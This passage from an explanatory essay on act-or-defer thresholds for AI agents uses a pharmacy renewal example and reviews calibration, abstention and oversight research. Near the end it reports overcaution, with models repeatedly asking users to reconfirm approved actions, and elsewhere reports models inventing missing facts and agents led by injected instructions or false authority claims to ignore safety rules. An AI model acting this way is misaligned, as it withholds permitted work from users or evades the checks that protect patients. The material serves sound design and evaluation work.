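Someone has to justify the figures of 100, 10 and 1. Only their ratios matter, so a service can start from whatever it can measure. Suppose a review costs £5 in pharmacist time. If one wrong renewal in 50 puts a patient in hospital, and the service values that outcome at £25,000 including the harm to the patient, a wrong renewal costs £500 on average, as much as 100 reviews. If a wrong refusal leads to phone calls and an urgent appointment that together cost £50, it costs as much as ten reviews.

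The £25,000 figure is partly a value judgment. *The threshold model revisited* criticises the original medical model for leaving out the decision-maker's values and preferences. A patient who once had a bad reaction may be more willing to wait two days for a pharmacist than a patient who is about to travel.

Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base a benchmark's penalties on real-world harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A pharmacy has an easier task because it has one application and knows its patients, but it still needs more than one set of costs. If a wrong renewal of a moisturising cream is assigned a cost of 5, the agent can renew when its confidence is above 0.80, but that threshold would be dangerously low for a blood thinner. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) likewise finds that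 no single confidence threshold suits every field in software that reads financial documents. Its formula also corrects for reviewers' mistakes, and it calls for people to estimate the costs or set them through a documented policy process.

Converting probabilities back into counts helps check the error costs. If the agent renews 600 requests a day at an average p of 0.995, about three will be unsafe. If the pharmacists find three a day unacceptable, they probably consider a wrong renewal worse than 100 reviews, and the figure of 100 should go up.

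An error costs more when it is harder to undo. A patient who receives a wrong refusal can phone the next morning, which keeps the cost near 10, but nobody can undo a dose already taken. If the dispensary held every automatic renewal for a day, and a second check caught 80% of the wrong ones at a cost of 5 each, a wrong renewal would cost 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 24 on average. The renewal threshold would then fall to about 0.958. The calculation should also include the cost of making every patient wait a day. Even so, making an action easier to undo can be more useful than trying to make the agent more certain.

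### When people dispute the costs

Pharmacists who agree about the possible harms of a wrong renewal may still disagree about how many reviews it is equivalent to. If their estimates range from 50 to 500, the renewal threshold lies somewhere between 0.98 and 0.998. They agree on what to do with requests outside that range, and the service can use past records to count the requests inside it. If there are 30 a day, deferring them all requires 30 reviews a day, and the service may decide that this is less work than settling the disagreement.

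Another approach is to agree on a limit instead of a cost. Pietraszek, whose work Hu credits for the ceiling on review costs, offers two such methods in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*. Bounded abstention caps the share of cases the system may defer and minimizes the cost of errors within that cap. Bounded improvement sets a target for reducing the cost of errors and meets it with the fewest abstentions. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) caps abstentions separately for each class. In the pharmacy, that would mean one limit on how many safe requests the agent defers and another for unsafe ones.

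A cap on reviews is easier to agree on because it corresponds to pharmacists' working hours, but it still implies a trade-off between wrong renewals and reviews. If the pharmacists can review 200 requests a day, and the agent can stay within that limit only by renewing every request that scores above 0.97, the service in effect treats one wrong renewal as being as bad as 33 reviews. Designers should calculate this figure and ask the pharmacists whether they accept it.

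For actions where an error would do the most harm, a fixed rule is better than a threshold. The more harmful an error is, the closer the threshold gets to 1, and nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.9999 from one of 0.99999. If a pharmacist must approve every opioid renewal, the decision to defer does not depend on p, so overconfidence in the model can't prevent the review. The pharmacist will also have to review many safe requests, so the list of drugs that require approval should be short.

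### Telling a model the threshold

Once a service has chosen a threshold, the simplest way to apply it might seem to be to put it in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose doing this in benchmarks. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the stated threshold. A model with probability p of being right can expect this score from answering:

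p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. In the pharmacy example, a correct renewal saves 1 compared with a review and a wrong one adds 99, which is the penalty for a threshold of 0.99.

In the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with thresholds like these on 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at the thresholds for penalties of 3 and 9, all four did worse than if they had never answered.

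Small models may barely respond to the threshold they are given. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was right, so poor confidence estimates can't be the whole explanation. A designer who saw only the 91% abstention rate might wrongly conclude that the models were applying the threshold.

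Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, to a recalibrated confidence score, so raising the threshold could never increase the number of answers. The results still depended on the score. When Moon calibrated the score on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the external threshold did worse at 0.75 than the simple instruction about the reply format.

### The thresholds models already use

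A model given no threshold still acts in some cases and escalates in others. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured where eight models switch between the two. Its theory assigns one cost to a person's review and another to acting on a wrong prediction. If confidence is perfectly calibrated, the best threshold is again Chow's, 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost, or 75% when an error costs four times as much as a review.

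The models predicted whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, whether a lender would approve loans, whether readers would label Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. Each prompt included a statement of how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made its prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The lower the threshold, the more readily the model acts instead of escalating.

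The last column below, calculated by inverting their formula, shows how many times worse than a review an error would have to be for each threshold to be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
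| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted straight line predicts escalation more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts did not mention costs. However, neither model size nor model family predicts them. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalates less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. Switching models within the same supplier could therefore change how many requests reach the pharmacist, even with the same prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found an even lower default in a different task, where Gemma 27B usually abstained only when its confidence fell below 38.6%.

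DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the accuracy statement and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate was close on average (80% against an actual 78%), but it was as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. A constant bias shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, so if the renewal agent always overstates p by two points, a threshold of 0.99 works like one of 0.97.

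They then tried to correct the decisions by telling the models that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, by letting them reason longer, or both. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the best policy for that cost ratio.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

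Stating the cost barely helped Qwen unless the model could also reason about it. Reasoning without the cost statement improved Qwen's predictions but made it escalate less, so its decisions were no better overall. GPT-5-mini improved with the cost statement alone, perhaps because its lowest setting still allows some reasoning. The results with extended reasoning are less precise because those runs used only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 for the others. Even in the best result, about one decision in eight was wrong, and the cost ratio was far less extreme than the pharmacy's.

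Fine-tuning produced much higher scores. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with 1. The trained model made the right choice in 98.3% to 100% of cases across cost ratios from 2 to 50 and several ways of wording the cost. It scored 100% on the film task, which was not in its training data.

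But the prompt had included the accuracy figure. When the researchers removed it, the share of right choices fell to about 84% on hotel bookings and loans. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy figure it had made up, typically between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 4, where the threshold is at the bottom of that range, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. With the pharmacy's threshold of 99%, an invented figure of 80% would send every request to the pharmacist. Ordinary code can compare p with 0.99 without any training, but it needs a value of p that comes from the evidence.

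## Judging whether the evidence meets the threshold

Designers can estimate p, the probability that renewing is safe, from the model, the records or past cases, and each source can mislead in a different way.

### Confidence and sufficiency

Suppose the agent assigns p = 0.5 to two requests. For the first, it has 1,000 similar past requests, 500 of which turned out to be safe. For the second, it has no evidence, and 0.5 only means that it has no reason to lean either way. At the costs used earlier, both requests go to the pharmacist, but only the second needs more data. Laplace's rule estimates a probability from counts after adding one imaginary safe case and one imaginary unsafe case. Under that rule, one more safe case moves the first estimate from 0.5 to 0.5005 and the second to 0.67.

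The pipeline therefore needs to store both how likely the action is to be right and whether the evidence needed to judge it is available. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang et al., 2024) defines sufficient evidence for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The retrieved text is sufficient if it supports a definite, plausible answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

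Evidence can be sufficient under this definition even when the answer it supports is false. For example, a hospital letter that lists the wrong dose is sufficient evidence for that dose, so a sufficiency check can't replace an estimate of p.

### What the model's own signals are worth

The easiest way to get p is to ask the model for it, but a model's stated confidence can be badly off. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated of the models it tested but still underconfident on all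 four types of question. Newer models were not always better calibrated, so a service has to measure the calibration of each model it uses.

If a model's stated confidence is consistently wrong, past cases can be used to correct it. The simplest method groups labelled cases into bands by stated confidence and replaces each band's figure with the share of cases the model got right, so 98% becomes 83% if the model was right in 83% of that band. Isotonic regression does the same without fixed bands, by fitting a curve that never falls as stated confidence rises. Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve and can work with fewer cases.

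Recalibration corrects the level of the scores but can't make them more informative. If nearly every request has the same score, those requests will still share one score after recalibration, and an agent with a threshold of 0.99 will defer all of them if that score is lower. Choosing which cases to defer depends on how well the scores rank successes above failures. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and then attempt 87 of them. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.714, which is useful but far from reliable.

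Better prompts help somewhat. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gave models a written scale for confidence and told them to look for reasons they might be wrong before choosing a high score. This improved calibration in every model tested. Older models lost some accuracy, but flagship models released since 2025 did not.

Designers can also use the probability that a language model assigns to each token, or piece of a word, as it writes. A low probability can indicate that the answer is unreliable at that point. But probabilities also fall when more than one wording would fit, such as "renew" or "approve", and some suppliers don't provide them.

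Another method is to ask the agent the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. Semantic entropy refines this by first grouping the answers by meaning, so that two wordings of the same answer count as agreement. Both versions can detect guesses that vary between runs, but not a guess the agent makes every time. For example, if the agent always assumes that a missing kidney test was normal, it will reach the same wrong answer on every run.

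Yang and colleagues tested how well several of these signals predicted whether one small model, Qwen3-4B, could solve maths problems. The lowest token probability had a macro F1 score of 0.76, agreement across five answers 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75. Training the model to assess itself gave a score of 0.80. These differences are small, so the choice may depend on the extra computation needed to generate five answers.

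None of these signals can show that a test result belongs to another patient. To catch that, code has to compare each value the agent relies on with its source, checking that the patient number and drug code match and that the date is recent enough. This check is exact, but it can't detect mistakes in the record itself. If a patient stopped taking a tablet months ago and told nobody, the record still lists it and the check passes.

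### Rating sufficiency with a separate model

Code can't check whether a clinic letter explains a patient's dizziness, but a separate model can read the letter and rate whether it says enough. Joren and colleagues tested this kind of rating on 115 difficult examples that people had labelled. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the labels 93% of the time without seeing the right answers. However, about 6.5% of the examples it rated sufficient were not, so a pharmacy aiming for fewer than 1% wrong renewals could not rely on that rating alone.

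Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less often when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is appropriate, because the documents often contain the answer. But when the text was insufficient, the models often answered wrongly instead of abstaining, and the researchers suspect that context of any kind raises a model's confidence. These are 2024 models, but the risk applies to any agent that searches before it acts, since the search will nearly always return something.

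Models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the text was insufficient, sometimes from memory and sometimes by guessing between two options. Abstaining whenever the rater rated the text insufficient would have discarded those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead used the rating and the model's own confidence as inputs to a logistic regression that predicts errors. At a given coverage (the share of questions answered), this raised the share of correct answers compared with using confidence alone. The largest gain was between 2% and 10%, depending on the model, although in one setting the rating added nothing.

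A missing required fact rules out renewal, however high the model's confidence is. A renewal agent should therefore combine the signals this way only for evidence outside its list of required facts.

### A medication study

*Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (Socrates, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes the test closest to the pharmacy example. GPT-4o received the records of 92 emergency patients aged 65 or over, who were taking 626 oral medicines between them. For each medicine, the model first decided whether any published criterion for stopping it was relevant, then whether the criterion applied to the patient. Medical students did the same, and emergency physicians settled the disagreements.

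The model was good at finding relevant criteria but poor at applying them, and only 47% of its recommendations to stop a medicine were right. Missing or ambiguous information accounted for 39.3% of its errors. In one case it advised stopping a thiazide, a drug that can disturb the body's salts, without current salt levels. It relied on the patient's history of kidney disease, which can cause such disturbances but was not among the criteria.

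Socrates and colleagues then let the model defer its least confident decisions. They tried two measures of confidence, the model's stated confidence and a confidence-weighted vote across five samples. The vote worked slightly better. As the model deferred more cases, its F1 score (which balances missed recommendations against wrong ones) ranged from 0.62 to 0.73 with the vote and from 0.58 to 0.69 with stated confidence.

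They stress that confidence never fell below about 54%, even when the model was wrong. That minimum is weaker evidence than it looks, because the winner of a weighted vote between two options always has at least half the weight. The more serious problem is that the scores bunched near the top, so right and wrong recommendations received similar scores. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may do better, but a service can't assume so without repeating this kind of test.

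### Do models notice that they can't answer?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. The researchers made others by deleting the information before the final question in ordinary maths and science problems. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on well-known mysteries to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with details missing. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well.

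In the most cited result, two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. When one of them could reason for longer, its accuracy rose while its abstention stayed level or fell. The reasoning often expressed doubt, but the final answer was definite, and sometimes the model invented the missing detail. As *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out, the 24% comes from only two pairs of models. Kirichenko and colleagues also got mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1.

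Later work supports the main finding with more models. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their non-reasoning versions and with 83 people. The reasoning models were worse than both at abstaining. They identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning but kept going. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have an internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it.

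If the model identifies the gap but carries on, designers can train it to stop. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for ending their reasoning once they had determined whether anything was missing. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Kirichenko and colleagues found that counting expressions of doubt in the reasoning, which a designer might also try, produced more false alarms.

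The models in both studies are small or old by now. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models including the more recent GPT 5.4 family on 6,069 pairs of images and instructions for a robot. Within that family, model size barely affected how often the models abstained, and more reasoning effort made them abstain less.

On factual questions, the best models have improved quickly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests models on 6,000 questions and scores them from −100 to 100, penalizing wrong answers but not abstentions. A model that is right as often as it is wrong gets zero. The best score in November 2025 was 4.8, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* now lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Since the score is roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it must have got about 22% wrong. It therefore gave wrong answers,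 instead of abstaining, on about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right.

These benchmarks also mix two reasons for stopping. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that AbstentionBench sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable. A model is therefore marked wrong for declining an answerable question that is too hard for it, even though a pharmacy would want it to decline.

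### Training a model to abstain, or filtering its answers

Designers can train a model to abstain, or leave the model unchanged and filter its answers with a confidence threshold. Trained models often look better in comparisons. To find out why, *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at the same coverage.

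Selective risk at a given coverage can fall because the system answers more accurately or because it chooses better which answers to withhold. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. A filter withholds 200 answers, 120 of which are wrong, leaving 180 errors in 800 answers, a selective risk of 22.5%. If training also corrects 40 of the remaining errors, selective risk falls to 17.5%, even though the filter is no better at choosing what to withhold.

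Zhang and colleagues applied this split to TruthRL, a training method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Of the answers that TruthRL withheld, 84.3% would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% for a filter based on semantic entropy. The figure was only 59.5% for a filter based on average token probability, so using that filter as the comparison would have made TruthRL look far better at abstaining. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

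They then trained the same models for accuracy alone and filtered the results. When the filter was a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, the error rate was lower than TruthRL's in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. The advantage came from the one reasoning model. On the other two, the error rate was slightly higher than TruthRL's.

The stronger reason to filter is control, because changing a threshold changes coverage immediately. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining moved coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings, so a pharmacy whose reviewers were off sick could not easily adjust coverage that way. Both approaches carry a risk, because accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals. The classifier held up because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training, and a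 service should do the same whenever its model changes.

All of these questions had answers, so the result is about models that don't know the answer and may not apply when information is missing from the records. Shopify's sub-agents needed training mainly to recognise requests that their tools couldn't handle, and a confidence filter might have missed those requests.

### Certifying a threshold on held-out cases

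Operators who don't trust an agent's scores as probabilities can still count its errors. Suppose pharmacists check a random sample of the requests that the agent would have renewed. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 299 requests would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%. So 299 requests without an error support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Supporting the same claim takes 473 requests if the sample contains one error, and about 630 if it contains two. To support a rate below 0.1%, the operators would need nearly 3,000 requests without an error.

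This works for a threshold that the service fixed beforehand. If it tries several and keeps the best, each one is another chance to pass by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, give a method that allows for this:

1. Run the finished system on labelled cases that played no part in building it, and record a confidence score and whether each answer was right.
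2. Before looking at the results, list the thresholds to try.
3. For each threshold, count the cases that the system would accept and the errors among them.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, dividing the permitted 5% chance of a mistake equally among the thresholds.
5. Choose the loosest threshold whose bound is within the target. If none qualifies, report that the target is unattainable.

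A hypothetical test of the renewal agent uses 2,000 requests and a target of 1%. Because the test covers five thresholds, each bound must hold with 99% confidence.

| Renew when the score is above | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Within 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 0 | 0% | 1.1% | No |
| 0.97 | 900 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | Yes |
| 0.95 | 1,300 | 4 | 0.3% | 0.9% | Yes |
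| 0.90 | 1,600 | 11 | 0.7% | 1.3% | No |
| 0.80 | 1,800 | 25 | 1.4% | 2.2% | No |

The service would choose a threshold of 0.95. The strictest threshold fails even though it made no errors, because at 99% confidence an error-free run must include at least 459 cases. The threshold of 0.90 fails even though its observed error rate is under 1%. Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, this one doesn't need calibrated scores.

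The bounds in the table are Clopper–Pearson bounds, which use the exact probability of each number of errors. Dong and Shinnou also offer Hoeffding's simpler formula, which adds to the observed error rate a margin that depends only on the number of cases. It is a poor choice for strict targets, because showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% would take about 15,000 cases without an error, compared with 299 for Clopper–Pearson.

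In tests on seven open models and two sets of questions, the error rate among accepted answers usually stayed within the target. In one exception, with a target of 5%, Vicuna-13B got a certificate in only 14 of 100 random splits of the data, and its error rate in those 14 averaged 5.5%. One likely cause is that the experiments skipped the division in step 4. But even the full method only guarantees that bad certificates are rare among all attempts, including those that end in "unattainable". When most attempts fail, the few that pass tend to do so by luck. A service that only just gets its certificate should therefore check the threshold again on fresh cases.

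### A bound for each case

An average over all accepted cases hides differences between them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, calculate a separate bound for each new case from the past cases most like it. In their system, three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system:

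- reduces the debate to two numbers, the average probability of the leading answer and its lead over the runner-up;
- finds the 128, 256 and 512 past debates with the closest numbers, and the share of each group in which the leading answer was right;
- subtracts one allowance for the past cases not being identical to this one and another for their limited number;
- takes the highest of the three results as its lower bound on the chance of being right.

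If the bound reaches the required level, the system acts. Otherwise the debate continues, and after the fourth round the case goes to a person.

The threshold depends on the share of all cases in which the system is allowed to act wrongly. This allowance has to cover the chance that the bound is wrong (3% in the tests), the information lost by reducing a debate to two numbers (2%), and the risk that remains when the system acts. An allowance of 33% leaves 28% for the remaining risk, so the system acts when its bound reaches 72%.

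| Test | Error rate if it always acts | Budget | Share it acted on | Accuracy when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the system used only 9% to 12% of its budget on the first four tests, and that it mostly deferred on MuSR, where it had few past cases and a high error rate. But a system that always acted would have had an error rate below every budget in the table, so the guarantee made little difference here. The system did pick out cases on which it was more accurate, but an ordinary confidence threshold, tuned to act on the same share of cases, was about as accurate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the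 advantage of their method is that the threshold can be set in advance from a declared budget, without searching for it on each task.

The pharmacy could not use this version. Its allowance for limited sample size comes from Hoeffding's formula and is about 7.6 percentage points with 512 past cases, so the bound could not exceed 92.4% even if all 512 were correct. Reaching 99% would take about 30,000 similar past cases, all correct.

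### What the guarantees leave out

A certificate covers the average error rate across accepted cases, and the rate among borderline cases can be much higher. In the pharmacy's test, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 adds 300 requests and 7 errors, an error rate of 2.3%. With more data, the 0.90 threshold might well be certified, because the observed error rate across all the requests it accepts is only 0.7%. But if each wrong renewal costs 100, renewing the 300 added requests would cost 700, while having a pharmacist review them would cost 300. The service should therefore also check the error rate in the band just above its threshold and raise the threshold if that rate is over 1%.

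The average can also hide errors concentrated in one group of patients. If all four errors at 0.95 involved blood thinners, the certificate would still be valid, but the agent would be unsafe for patients taking those drugs. Wang and colleagues show how to extend their guarantee to separate groups, but each group needs enough cases of its own. For a rarely prescribed drug, collecting 299 checked requests might take years, so it is simpler to send every request for it to a pharmacist.

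A bound is also only as accurate as its labels. On one of their two sets of questions, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer. In a pharmacy, the labels come from pharmacists, who may miss the same drug interactions as the agent, or from outcomes that take months to appear.

Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, these bounds fail when new cases stop resembling the held-out ones. A new clinic, a change in prescribing guidelines, or an update to the model can each cause this. The agent may then be wrong much more often while remaining just as confident. Pharmacists can't detect this from the old certificate, so they have to keep checking a sample of automatic renewals after launch.

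## Enforcing the stop and routing the case to a person

A list of required facts and a tested threshold protect patients only if the agent can't renew a prescription until it has those facts and meets the threshold. Designers can put that rule in the agent's prompt, in the model's training, or in a checkpoint, which is code outside the model that inspects each proposed tool call and can block it.

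A prompt takes minutes to write, and it can cover situations that nobody thought to program. But the model reads it alongside the rest of the case, including the patient's messages and any letters on file. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite research in which false claims of authority, role-play and instructions hidden in tool results led agents to ignore their safety instructions. A patient who writes "my doctor has already approved this" may have the same effect without meaning to.

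Training can teach a model to notice gaps that code can't detect, as it did for Shopify's sub-agents, but those sub-agents still missed 30% of the requests they should have passed back. Changing a rule learned in training also means retraining the model, which a pharmacy can't do every time it adds a drug to its list.

Most agent frameworks let developers run code between the model's choice of a tool and the call itself. A checkpoint there runs on every call, regardless of how the model assessed the case, and the service can change the checkpoint's rules without changing the model. The checkpoint works only if the agent cannot bypass it. An agent that has the password to the prescribing system and can write its own programs could renew a prescription without calling the renewal tool, so the checkpoint should hold the password instead.

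### Comparing a prompt with a checkpoint

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared the two on 144 simulated scenarios. The agents worked either in a personnel department, where they could pay bonuses, or in computer operations, where they could restart servers and delete databases. In 120 hazardous scenarios, the agent lacked a detail, a confirmation or an approval that it needed. In the other 24, the safe controls, the user had supplied it and the agent should have gone ahead. Seven models each worked under three conditions:

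- **No policy:** the prompt told the agent to work efficiently and not to delay.
- **Prompt only:** the prompt asked it to avoid guessing unclear details and to make sure the user wanted any sensitive operation.
- **Checkpoint:** the agent had the prompt above, with one added instruction, and code around its tools.

The code looked for empty required fields and asked a separate GPT-4o model, the guard, whether the user had approved the action. The guard saw the conversation but not the agent's reasoning. A search for words such as "yes" or "confirm" would have been cheaper, but it would miss a user who writes "go ahead and delete the staging database", and anyone who learned the words could bypass it. After an action was completed, the code also queried the system up to five times to confirm that the action had taken effect.

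Three rates describe the results. The safety rate is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped. The usability rate is the share of safe control scenarios in which it did what the user had authorised. The informed refusal rate is the share of its stops in hazardous scenarios in which it named the unmet condition. An agent that refuses everything has a safety rate of 100% and a usability rate of zero, so the two rates should be read together.

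Each cell below gives the percentage with no policy, with the prompt only and with the checkpoint.

| Model | Safety | Usability | Informed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 / 83.3 / 90.0 | 79.2 / 4.2 / 91.7 | 79.7 / 93.5 / 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3 / 77.5 / 90.0 | 70.8 / 79.2 / 83.3 | 83.1 / 86.7 / 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 / 63.3 / 87.5 | 91.7 / 83.3 / 75.0 | 49.2 / 68.8 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2 / 75.8 / 90.8 | 25.0 / 4.2 / 75.0 | 95.0 / 96.5 / 100 |
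| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 / 75.8 / 90.0 | 29.2 / 8.3 / 79.2 | 95.6 / 98.2 / 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 81.7 / 90.8 | 45.8 / 62.5 / 91.7 | 84.3 / 79.4 / 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2 / 77.5 / 88.3 | 54.2 / 66.7 / 83.3 | 77.0 / 75.2 / 100 |

The prompt made every model safer, but its effect on usability was unpredictable. GPT-4o carried out 19 of the 24 authorised actions without a policy but only one with the prompt. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found that GPT-4o and the Claude models kept asking users to confirm what they had already confirmed. The same prompt made GPT-5.4-mini and both Gemini models more usable. A service that relies on a prompt therefore has to measure both safety and usability for its own model, and again when the model changes.

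With the checkpoint, every model had a safety rate between 87.5% and 91% and a usability rate between 75% and 92%. Safety was 7 to 24 percentage points higher than with the prompt alone. Usability also rose for every model except Llama.

The usability result is hard to interpret because the prompt also included a one-sentence instruction not to ask again once the user had approved an action. Such repeated asking had made GPT-4o almost unusable. No condition tested the instruction without the checkpoint, so it may account for some of the recovery. The safety gain is more convincing, because an instruction to stop asking should, if anything, make an agent less cautious.

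The usability figures also rest on very few cases. With 22 successes out of 24, GPT-4o's true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 99%. That range assumes the 24 cases are independent, but the full set of 144 scenarios consists of 24 originals and five model-written paraphrases of each, so the safe controls probably come from only four originals. The counts of hazardous scenarios by type of gap (36, 54 and 24) add up to 114, not the stated 120. The missing six may be a scenario with a malicious command attached and its five paraphrases, which the paper describes separately from the three types. All the tasks were simulated, and none involved medical records.

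With the checkpoint in place, about one hazardous scenario in ten still didn't count as a stop. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute this to agents that declined in their own words without calling a tool, so the checkpoint never ran. If they are right, nothing dangerous happened in those cases, but there is no structured record of the stop. If a renewal agent wrote "I can't help with this" and finished, the patient would be left waiting for an answer, and no pharmacist would know to provide one.

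The pipeline therefore needs a second piece of code that runs when the agent finishes and checks whether it renewed, refused or escalated the request. If the agent did none of these, the code sends the request to the pharmacist. At the end of each day, the three counts should add up to 1,000.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

The renewal agent has a handful of tools, so its designers can list what each one requires. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, can run almost any command on a programmer's computer. By default it used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the replacement, which puts each action through a series of tests:

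1. If the action only reads or searches files, or the user has set a rule allowing it, it runs. Auto mode ignores rules that are broad enough to permit any program, because dangerous commands could use them to skip the later tests.
2. If the action edits a file inside the project folder, it runs, because programmers can review such edits and reverse them.
3. Anything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that answers "block" or "allow" without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it answers "allow", the action runs.
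4. If it answers "block", the same model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and its second answer decides.

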